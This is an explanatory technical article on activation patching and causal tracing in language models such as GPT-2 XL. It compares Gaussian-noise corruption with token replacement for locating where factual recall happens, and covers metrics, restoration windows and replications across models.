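# Gaussian Noise and Token Replacement in Experiments That Locate Factual Recall in Language Models

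## How patching experiments locate factual recall

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the right word, "Paris". The model learns such facts during training, which adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, to make it better at predicting text. To find out where among those weights the facts are stored, researchers use activation patching. They corrupt the tower's name in the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restore pieces of the original computation to see which ones bring "Paris" back. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes the method as a standard tool in the field and notes that its results depend on the prompts, how they are corrupted, the size of the restored pieces, and the measure of success. In factual recall experiments, researchers corrupt the prompt either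 by adding random noise to the subject's name or by replacing it with a different name.

### Inside a transformer

The experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They often use GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. It is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers can inspect every part of it.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; a name like "Eiffel" may come out as several fragments. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sentence. From there the vector at each position passes through the layers, and every layer adds two contributions to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step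 as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ the output of its MLP. Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream. Any vector that the network computes along the way is an activation. Weights stay the same from prompt to prompt; activations do not.

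Attention moves information between positions. Its output at one position depends on the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, never at later ones, and it consists of several heads working in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

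$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\text{Logit}(t)}}{\sum_u e^{\text{Logit}(u)}}$$

The name of the tower therefore enters the network at the subject's positions, while the answer comes out at the last position, that of the word "in". Only attention moves information between positions, so at some depth it has to carry information about the tower to the last position. It might carry little more than the tower's identity, in which case later layers at the last position retrieve the city. Or it might carry the city itself, because MLPs at the subject's positions have already retrieved it. Researchers use experiments on the location of recall to distinguish between such possibilities.

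### Three runs on one fact

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is "The Eiffel Tower", the relation is expressed by "is in", and the object is "Paris". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The experiments damage only the subject in the prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same prompt with the subject damaged or swapped, and "Paris" loses much of its probability. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with the stored clean one. The model then completes the run from this mix of corrupted and clean activations, without further intervention.

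Noise corruption leaves the prompt's words unchanged but adds random numbers to the embedding of every subject token, just after the lookup and before the first layer. The tokens of "is in" keep their ordinary embeddings. The random numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the model's token embeddings and ran each prompt with ten different draws.

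Token replacement changes the words in the prompt rather than adding noise to their embeddings. The corrupted prompt becomes "The Colosseum is in", an ordinary sentence whose correct ending is "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this symmetric token replacement. In their factual experiments, they use each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The two subjects must have the same number of tokens because each activation is patched into the same token position it came from.

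Suppose the experimenter restores the clean MLP output of layer 17 at the last subject token. The copied vector is the same under noise and replacement, but the surrounding activations differ because the noise run has scrambled subject embeddings and the replacement run is about the Colosseum.

Repeating the patched run for every layer and position gives a grid of effects, which researchers use as a map of recall. The interesting effects lie between the input and the output, because the setup guarantees the results at either end. Restoring the top-layer vector at the last position fully recovers the clean answer, as Meng and colleagues point out, since the model computes its output from that vector alone. Restoring all the subject's embeddings at once merely undoes the corruption.

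The results also depend on which activation the experimenter restores. A full residual-stream vector contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so a large effect at layer 15 shows that useful information is present by that point, but not which layer supplied it. Restoring only the MLP output or only the attention output comes closer to testing what one component contributes.

### Measuring the patching effect

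The patching effect is the distance by which the patched run moves the output from its corrupted value towards its clean value. Its size depends on the metric. Write $r$ for the correct answer and mark the clean, corrupted and patched runs with cl, $*$ and pt. The simplest metric is the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{probability effect} = P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_{*}(r)$$

The other common metric is the logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer $r'$:

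$$\text{LD}(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_{*}}{\text{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \text{LD}_{*}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Values can fall outside this range, for instance when a restored activation pushes the output further from "Paris" than the corruption did.

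The following numbers are invented, for an experiment with "The Colosseum" as the replacement subject.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 | 0.01 |
| Patched | 13 | 14 | −1 | 0.14 |

The probability effect is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The patch raises the logit difference by 3 out of a possible 9, so the normalized effect is 0.33, although "Rome" is still the more likely answer.

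In this calculation, the wrong answer $r'$ is "Rome", the correct ending of the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", so the model should shift towards it. Noise corruption leaves $r'$ undefined because it doesn't replace the Eiffel Tower with another landmark whose city could serve as the wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda use "Rome" from the paired prompt so that they can compute the same metric for both methods. The baselines still differ, because replacement actively promotes "Rome" and noise isn't expected to. A normalized effect of 0.33 can therefore represent recovery from two different kinds of error.

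Both metrics can mislead. In the invented corrupted run, another patch might leave the logit for "Paris" at 11 and lower the logit for "Rome" from 15 to 12. The logit difference would again rise to −1 and the normalized effect would again be 0.33, although the patch restored no information about Paris. With the other logits unchanged, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.01 to 0.02. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this kind of false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the individual logits.

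Probability has a different weakness because it depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. A probability near zero also has little room to fall, so, as Zhang and Nanda argue, experiments that measure probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference on balance. A third metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer.

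### Restoring and inserting

The procedure so far restores clean activations in a corrupted run. An experimenter can also do the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run and checking whether the model stops predicting "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms. Both terms apply whether the corruption is Gaussian noise or a replaced subject.

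Restoring one clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient for recall. If the correct answer returns while the subject remains corrupted, the activation is sufficient in combination with everything the corruption left intact, including the relation's tokens and the later layers' ability to use the restored activation. Inserting one corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity. If the model then fails to give the correct answer, the clean activation was necessary.

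Restoring a clean output in a corrupted run can give very different results from inserting a corrupted output into a clean run. Suppose two MLP layers at the last subject token each add enough evidence for "Paris" on their own. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so the experimenter finds both. Corrupting either one changes nothing, because the other layer still provides enough evidence, so the experimenter finds neither. If the answer instead requires both contributions, restoring one layer at a time doesn't recover the answer, while corrupting either one removes it.

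Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as OR and AND gates, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Inserting corrupted activations recovers every input of an AND gate but can miss inputs of an OR gate; restoring clean activations does the reverse. Patching in either direction recovers inputs whose effects add up. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that take part in recall, whichever corruption method is used.

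Restoration maps tend to leave out the earlier steps of a computation, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into the answer. When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The restored neuron already carries the result of the earlier steps, so those steps need not appear in the map. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run, by contrast, reveals the head, the neuron and both embeddings. A peak in a restoration map of factual recall may likewise mark where the model combines information that it retrieved across earlier layers.

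### Sliding windows

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. For a point plotted at layer $l$, they restored layers $l-4$ to $l+5$, cutting the range off at the ends of the network. Moving this window along the layers produces a sliding-window plot, in which each point shows the joint effect of a group of layers.

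Restoring a window of ten layers at once makes it harder to tell which layer matters. If layer 15 alone had an effect, it would fall inside every window plotted from layer 10 to layer 19, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide. The joint effect can also exceed the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and that several layers may jointly perform a step that none performs alone. They recommend trying single layers first and attributing a window's result to the window as a whole.

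### From causal mediation to causal tracing

The logic of these experiments is older than transformers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), considered a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. How much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin? Pearl's answer was to imagine withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. With $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z$ for aspirin intake and $Y$ for the outcome, the average indirect effect is

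$$\text{NIE}(x, x^*; Y) = E(Y_{x^*, Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The first term describes an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would if treated. This is hard to measure in medicine, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Neural networks avoid this problem, because an experimenter can run the same prompt under both conditions and copy any intermediate value from one run into the other.

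In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man". According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, this work popularized the search for model components that cause a given behaviour.

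Vig and colleagues swapped words in the prompt and inserted the swapped prompt's activation into the original run. Two years later, Meng and colleagues applied a version of this method, called causal tracing, to facts. They made two changes. They corrupted the input with noise, which works for any fact without a search for a matching subject, and they restored clean activations into the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda later kept the direction of restoration and varied the corruption, which separates the effect of the corruption from the effect of the direction.

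That choice matters because Pearl's formula defines an indirect effect for a pair of conditions, $x$ and $x^*$. In both kinds of factual experiment, $x$ is the intact Eiffel Tower prompt, but $x^*$ adds noise to the subject in one and replaces it with the Colosseum in the other. The experiments therefore estimate different quantities even when they restore the same activation. Meng and colleagues, using noise, found a strong effect in middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, while Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak there with token replacement. Because the two methods give different results, it is unclear what the experiments have located.

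## Causal tracing with Gaussian noise

The claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last subject token comes from Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL. They averaged the results over 1,000 factual prompts.

### Choosing the facts and adding the noise

The researchers first had to find facts that GPT-2 XL could recall. They used CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records they had built to test edits to facts a model has learned. They gave the model prompts based on the dataset and generated text by always taking the most probable next token. If the output contained the correct object before any other capitalized word, they counted the fact as known and used the text up to the object as the prompt for causal tracing. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

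The model could pass without being confident, and the correct token's probability averaged only 27.0% over the 1,000 prompts. A typical prompt is therefore less clear-cut than the Space Needle example that the paper uses to introduce the method. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) reproduced that example in code, and GPT-2 XL assigned "Seattle" a probability of 97.6% after "The Space Needle is in downtown".

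Arora then added noise to the subject's four tokens ("Needle" is split into two). The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1346, three times the standard deviation σ of GPT-2 XL's token embeddings, and it cut the probability of "Seattle" to 2.6%. The tokens "Los" and "San" became slightly more probable than "Seattle", and Toronto, Chicago, Houston and Atlanta were only a little less probable. No token stood out, but the top predictions still corresponded to North American cities, because the words "is in downtown" had kept their ordinary embeddings and were enough to indicate the type of answer.

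The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and therefore nine times their variance. After the addition, the original embedding accounts for only about a tenth of the total variance. Some random draws do more damage than others, so averaging over ten draws per prompt gives a steadier result than a single draw.

Across the 1,000 prompts, the noise lowered the correct answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues call this drop between the clean and corrupted runs the total effect and report it as 18.6 percentage points.

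### What restoration recovered

The researchers measured the effect, in percentage points of probability, of restoring three types of activation: the hidden state (the residual-stream vector after a layer), the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs, and the outputs of ten neighbouring attention layers. The average effects at the last subject token peaked as follows.

| Restored at the last subject token | Highest average effect | Share of the 18.6-point total |
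|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, window of ten layers | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, window of ten layers | 1.6 points | 9% |

Restoring a single vector, at one position in one layer, recovered almost half of what the noise had removed, even though the rest of the subject remained noisy. The shares in the table don't add up to 100% because a hidden state already contains the outputs of the MLP and attention layers before it.

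The paper's appendix reports restored probabilities instead of effects, and one of them doesn't match the main text. The average after restoring the layer-15 state is 15.0%, which is 6.5 points above the corrupted 8.47%, but the main text reports an effect of 8.7 points. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best MLP window, which agrees with the reported effect of 6.6 points apart from rounding. An earlier draft, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, has the same probabilities (27.0%, 8.47% and 15.0%) but gives the standard deviation of the noise as 0.1, so some of the appendix may be left over from runs with weaker noise. Comparing the main text's effects with one another is safer than combining them with the appendix's probabilities.

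Causal tracing also found a late site at the last token of the prompt. Restoring a window of attention layers centred on layer 32 there raised the probability to 16.5%, according to the same appendix, slightly more than the best MLP window achieved at the subject. Meng and colleagues found this late site unsurprising, since it lies immediately before the prediction. The early site was the new finding, because nothing in the setup guarantees that one token in the middle of the sentence would matter so much only a third of the way through the layers. The researchers also plotted 95% confidence intervals around their averages, and the peaks at both sites stood out clearly from the surrounding layers.

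Averaging by layer hides much variation between facts. When the researchers chose the best layer separately for each text, restoring one hidden state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average, and restoring the best MLP window anywhere in the prompt raised it to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Part of this improvement arises because picking the highest of many measurements favours those that are high by chance. But the improvement would also arise if different facts peaked at different layers. Layer 15 would then be where many peaks overlap, and not necessarily where a typical fact peaks.

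Confident predictions also have more influence on the averages. A prompt like the Space Needle one can contribute up to 95 percentage points, whereas a prompt on which the clean model gives the right answer only 10% probability can contribute at most 10, unless a patch raises that probability above its clean value. The map therefore describes the facts that GPT-2 XL predicts confidently more accurately than the ones it only just gets right.

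### Severing the MLPs

The window experiment shows that clean MLP outputs help to restore the answer. It doesn't show how a hidden state from an earlier layer, restored on its own, comes to have an effect. Its information might pass through the later MLPs at that token, or attention might carry it straight to another position. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues repeated the trace with the MLPs at the last subject token disconnected:

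1. They ran the corrupted prompt and stored the output of every MLP at that token.
2. They ran it again and restored the clean hidden state at one layer, as in an ordinary trace.
3. For the rest of the run, they held the MLP outputs at that token at the stored corrupted values, so the restored state could not change them. Attention continued to work normally, as did the MLPs at other positions.
4. They compared the resulting effect with the effect of restoring the same state while the MLPs were working.

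Write $E(l)$ for the effect of restoring the state after layer $l$ in the ordinary trace and $E_{\text{sev}}(l)$ for its effect with the MLPs severed. The difference

$$G(l) = E(l) - E_{\text{sev}}(l)$$

is the part of the effect that depends on later MLPs at that token. In the lowest layers it was large, because the restored states lost most of their effect once the MLPs could no longer respond to them. In higher layers it was small, and restoring a state there worked almost as well without the MLPs as with them.

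A clean state from a low layer thus contains the information the MLPs need, but the model can't make much use of it until they have processed it. By the higher layers this processing is done, and attention can pass on the result. The change happens in the middle layers, where the MLP windows also had their strongest effect. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone, because the windows test whether clean MLP outputs are sufficient to improve the answer, while severing tests whether the effect of a restored early state depends on the MLPs.

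The frozen MLPs keep adding outputs computed from the noisy name, so freezing them may interfere with the restored state as well as depriving it of their usual contribution. The experiment also doesn't show what the MLPs compute. An MLP that recognized "Space", "Need" and "le" as the name of a single landmark would produce the same gap as one that retrieved "Seattle", provided that later steps needed the recognized name.

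### From activations to stored facts

Meng and colleagues proposed the following mechanism based on these results. When the model processes the last token of a subject's name, each middle-layer MLP receives a vector that encodes the subject and produces an output that encodes memorized properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate over several layers. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

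This hypothesis combines several claims that could be true or false independently. The contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 points and the severing experiment support the claim that MLPs do the recalling. The claim that they do it in middle layers rests on where the effects peaked, at layer 15 for hidden states and around layer 17 for MLP windows, although a window of ten layers can't single out layer 17. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token rests on the weaker average effects at the other tokens of the name and at the words after it.

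The claim that the MLPs store the facts goes beyond what causal tracing measures. Tracing changes activations but not weights, so it cannot directly show what any weight contains. The inference from activations to weights relies on the view, put forward by Geva and colleagues in 2021, that an MLP works like a lookup table. Its first matrix and nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a pattern, the key, which might identify the Space Needle. Its second matrix turns the key into an output, the value, which might include the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

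An MLP's only input is the vector at its own position, so if its output contains information about Seattle that its input lacked, that information must come from its weights. However, restoring the MLP's output does not establish that the input lacked it. Earlier layers could have already retrieved the city, with the middle layers strengthening that information or converting it into a form that attention can use. The small effect of attention at the last subject token makes it less likely that attention brought the answer in from another position, but it does little to rule out retrieval by earlier MLPs.

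Meng and colleagues went further and suggested that any middle layer could store any fact. They based this on earlier evidence that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. If they are right, the peak at layer 15 reflects where this model happened to store its facts, not a special property of that layer. They tested the storage claim by changing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP with an editing method called ROME. However, edits are a different type of evidence from traces, and an edit can succeed at a layer even if the original fact was not stored there.

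The draft instead described the two sites as "knowing" and "saying", with the early site retrieving abstract knowledge of the subject and the late site selecting the word that expresses it. The difference between MLPs and attention at the two sites is consistent with this reading, but it is also consistent with a model that only identifies the subject at the early site and looks up its city later.

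### Other noise and other tokens

To test how much the map depends on the choice of noise, the researchers tried several alternatives. One was uniform noise, with all values between −3σ and 3σ equally likely. Another was Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as a sample of real token embeddings. Covariance measures how the embeddings' coordinates vary together, so this noise has roughly the same shape as the distribution of embeddings, whereas the standard noise spreads equally in every direction.

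The researchers obtained causal traces with both alternatives. In each case the total effect was large enough to measure but smaller than with the standard noise, as would be expected, since both alternatives are weaker as well as differently shaped. The strengths below are calculated from the stated distributions, assuming that the noise is independent of the embedding and that the researchers added it to the embedding in every case.

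| Noise | Standard deviation | Original embedding's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, main experiments | 3σ | 10% |
| Gaussian, earlier draft | 2.2σ | 17% |
| Uniform between −3σ and 3σ | 1.7σ | 25% |
| Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real embeddings | about σ | 50% |

The draft's noise level of 0.1 is about 2.2σ, so it effectively tests Gaussian noise weaker than 3σ. The draft reports the same two sites over 1,000 facts, with MLPs dominant at the early one, so the qualitative result doesn't seem to depend on using exactly 3σ.

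The effect of the noise matched to real embeddings depends on whether it was added to the subject's embeddings or replaced them. Replacement would delete the subject and leave a random vector with roughly the statistics of a real token. With addition, the original name would still account for half the variance, and the average embedding would shift. Meng and colleagues say the noise was "drawn" from the matched distribution and never mention replacement, so they presumably added it, as they did with the standard noise. The smaller total effect fits that reading, since deleting the subject should do at least as much damage as the standard noise, which leaves a tenth of the variance to the name. If they did add it, the check doesn't show what happens when the model receives subject embeddings that resemble real ones.

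Another check tested whether the position of the noise explained the importance of the last subject token. In the main experiments, this is also the last token with noise on it, so it might seem important only because restoring a clean state works best where the corruption ends. The researchers corrupted the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat, which they attributed to the model's difficulty in processing the relation, but the MLP peak stayed at the last subject token, both in individual examples and in the averages. This is the most informative of the checks because it tests a specific alternative explanation that doesn't predict the observed result.

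Meng and colleagues also compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, a method that estimates an activation's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. The integrated gradients maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs. They present this as a reason to prefer causal tracing.

None of these checks replaced the subject with another real one. The draft describes substitution as an alternative to noise, and its opening figure uses it. The researchers copied hidden states from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into a sentence about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and at two sites the copied vector switched the predicted sport from basketball to soccer. The draft also includes an example with substituted subjects among the traces that the researchers took to suggest a decisive role for MLPs. But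 these are single illustrations. The researchers used noise for the averages over 1,000 facts, so they had no systematic comparison between the two types of corruption.

### Names that break the pattern

For some facts, an earlier subject token matters more than the last one. In one trace by Meng and colleagues, the model places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo. Restoring states at "Mitsubishi" helped recover this answer, but restoring them at "Electric" made it less likely. Similarly, the decisive word was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

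Two of these names seem easy to explain. "Mitsubishi" and "Windows" are enough to suggest Tokyo and Microsoft, so the model can begin the lookup before it processes the rest of the name. By contrast, the letters of "NTFS" mean little separately, and the usual peak appears at the last letter when the model outputs Microsoft as the developer. "Madame" is harder to explain as a lookup because it identifies no one in particular. It does suggest someone French, though, and a model could predict a French city from that without any stored facts about Madame de Montesson.

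In another example, GPT-2 XL correctly outputs that a musician plays the piano, but restoring any window of MLPs within the name makes little difference. The researchers suggest that the model was relying on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. The fact counted as known because the answer was right, but a correct guess from context would also pass that test. An unknown share of the 1,000 prompts may therefore measure guessing instead of recall. Such cases would tend to lower the average peak at the subject, so they cast more doubt on its exact height than on its existence.

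### GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and smaller models

Meng and colleagues also traced facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights and 44 layers. They reduced the noise to a standard deviation of 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX because these models have smaller embeddings. The maps again showed an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs played a large role, and a late site where attention dominated. Smaller versions of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern.

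The one difference in GPT-J was that restoring attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in the first few layers, which was much less apparent in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suspected that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name in just one or two layers.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) examined this difference more closely in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They introduced MEMIT, a method that edits several layers at once, and needed to decide which layers to edit. For GPT-J, they traced 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, using noise of three standard deviations, ten draws per fact and windows of ten layers. A ten-layer window covers more than a third of GPT-J, compared with about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so it locates effects less precisely in GPT-J.

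The researchers then repeated the severing experiment, once with the MLPs at the last subject token frozen and once with the attention layers there frozen. Freezing attention hardly changed the effects of restored states. Freezing the MLPs reduced them considerably in the lower layers, and the reduction faded after layer 8. The researchers concluded that early attention helps GPT-J assemble the subject's name but is not an important step in recalling facts about it. This control is useful because it shows that freezing just any component at that token doesn't produce that reduction. However, it tests only what happens after the restored state, and the attention that matters may already have happened by then.

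The severing results led Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues to edit layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. Both ranges lie in the first third of their models, and the layer-15 peak in GPT-2 XL falls about a third of the way through. "Middle layers" is therefore a loose description of where the noise experiments find recall, and is more useful for distinguishing these layers from the late site than for giving their position in the network.

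The replications found the early site in more than one model, but they all corrupted the subject in the same way, so they can't show that the site is independent of the noise.

### The same recipe in 2026

Researchers have continued to use the procedure, often with the original settings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies noise of three standard deviations to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and reports an early and a late site in all four models it traces. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses three standard deviations, for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses both the three standard deviations and the ten draws outside factual recall. It adds noise to an analyst's presentation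 in the prompt and measures how the model's numerical estimate changes.

Experiments that set the noise at three standard deviations don't all compute the standard deviation the same way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* takes it over the embeddings of subject tokens, while *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* takes it over the model's embedding matrix, in which a rare token counts as much as a common one. Arora describes the original as a standard deviation over a large dataset, where common tokens would count more often. Two experiments with "three standard deviations" of noise may therefore damage even the same model by different amounts.

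Other researchers have extended noise corruption to new parts of the prompt and new kinds of input. *PRISM Edit* (2026) separates the subject's contribution from that of a time expression, for facts that change over time. It describes earlier tracing work as locating recall in "early" MLP layers, not middle ones. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) compares written and spoken prompts in SpiritLM, a model that handles both. To add noise to a spoken subject, the researchers must first identify which stretch of audio tokens corresponds to its name.

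## Noise and token replacement compared on the same facts

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the peak depends on the noise by applying both corruptions to the same facts in GPT-2 XL. They restored the same MLP outputs at the same token and used the same metrics, so only the method of corrupting the subject differed.

### Facts in pairs

Token replacement requires a second subject for every fact. Zhang and Nanda therefore built PairedFacts, a dataset of 145 pairs of prompts selected from CounterFact and from Known1000, another dataset by Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair contain the same number of tokens but have different answers. The paper prints four of the pairs:

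| First subject | Second subject | Rest of the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | Kinkakuji Temple | is in the city of | Paris / Kyoto |
| Wii MotionPlus | Chromebook Pixel | is developed by | Nintendo / Google |
| Honus Wagner | Don Shula | professionally plays the sport of | baseball / football |
| Schreckhorn | Afghanistan | belongs to the continent of | Europe / Asia |

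In each of these pairs the relation has the same wording, so the swap changes only the subject. But the two subjects aren't always the same kind of thing. The Schreckhorn is a mountain and Afghanistan is a country, so swapping them changes more than the continent.

Each prompt in the 145 pairs serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, which gives 290 comparisons. For the noise runs, the researchers followed Meng and colleagues' original procedure.

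GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers in PairedFacts an average probability of 49.0%. (The paper's main text calls this figure an accuracy, but the appendix describes it as the probability of the correct token.) The average for the 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues traced was 27.0%. Because the model is more confident on PairedFacts on average, peak heights measured in probability aren't comparable between the two papers. This doesn't affect the comparison between noise and replacement, which uses the same prompts for both.

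The average logit difference on clean prompts is 6.85. A difference of that size makes the correct answer about 940 times as probable as its partner's answer, so GPT-2 XL rarely gives the two similar probabilities.

### The peak near layer 16

For the main comparison, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token, half as many as Meng and colleagues had. A point plotted at layer 16 therefore shows the joint effect of layers 14 to 18. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, close to the earlier peak at layer 17. Token replacement produced no clear peak in either probability or logit difference.

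They repeated the experiment with windows of three and ten layers. The peak was again higher under noise, and across window sizes it was two to five times as high as under replacement.

Restoring the middle MLPs after a subject swap still helped the model recover the answer, though the peak was between a fifth and a half as high as with Gaussian noise. These layers hardly stood out from the others, which is a problem for a localization method because it has to show that some layers matter more than the rest.

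Both corruptions also gave large effects in the first three layers. Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the MLP in layer 0 strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. The effect covers three points because the five-layer windows centred on layers 0, 1 and 2 all include layer 0, while the window centred on layer 3 does not. The input to the first MLP is little more than the token's embedding plus what the first attention layer added, so restoring the MLP's output presumably gives the model back the token's identity. This is a good reason to ignore the early effect when asking whether middle layers stand out, but it doesn't show that the first MLP is irrelevant to recall.

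### Unequal starting points

The comparison may be unfair because the two corruptions lower the logit difference by different amounts, with replacement lowering it more. Let $D$ be the average clean logit difference, here 6.85. With replacement, the corrupted run for the Eiffel Tower is the clean run for Kinkakuji Temple with the two answers exchanged, so the average corrupted logit difference across the dataset is exactly $-D$. For full recovery, a patch has to raise this average by $2D$, or 13.7.

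If noise erased the subject completely, the two prompts in a pair would become identical. Any remaining preference for "Paris" over "Kyoto" would favour the right answer for one prompt and the wrong answer for the other, so the average would be zero. A patch would then only have to cover the distance $D$.

Normalization compensates for this in a simple case. Suppose that a group of MLPs adds $c$ to the logit difference in favour of the right answer on every clean prompt, and that contributions from different parts of the model add up. After noise, restoring the group brings back $c$. After replacement, the group is adding $c$ in favour of the wrong city, and restoring it exchanges $-c$ for $+c$. The normalized effects are

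$$\text{noise: } \frac{c}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{replacement: } \frac{2c}{2D} = \frac{c}{D}$$

If this simple picture were right, the two methods would agree. Their results differ by a factor of two to five, which is evidence that the effect of the restored outputs depends on what the rest of the model computes in the corrupted run. The longer distance alone can't explain the gap.

Probability offers no such compensation. Imagine that the model could choose only between the two answers in a pair, and that a patch recovers 30% of the logit difference under either corruption:

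| Corruption | Logit difference before and after the patch | Probability of the right answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that erases the subject | 0 → 2.06 | 50% → 89% |
| Replacement | −6.85 → −2.74 | 0.1% → 6% |

The probability effect is 39 points with noise and 6 with replacement, although the normalized logit effect is the same for both. The numbers will differ in real models, which choose among thousands of tokens, but replacement still starts from a probability much nearer to zero. A higher peak in probability with noise would therefore prove little on its own. The result on the logit difference is the evidence against the original map.

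### The last subject token and the ones before it

Meng and colleagues located recall at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. To examine the claim about the last token, Zhang and Nanda restored five-layer MLP windows at every token in the prompt. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last token had the larger effect.

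| Corruption | Metric | Ratio | Last token's share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Probability | 4.33 | 81% |
| Replacement | Logit difference | 1.22 | 55% |
| Noise | Probability | 1.74 | 64% |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.77 | 44% |

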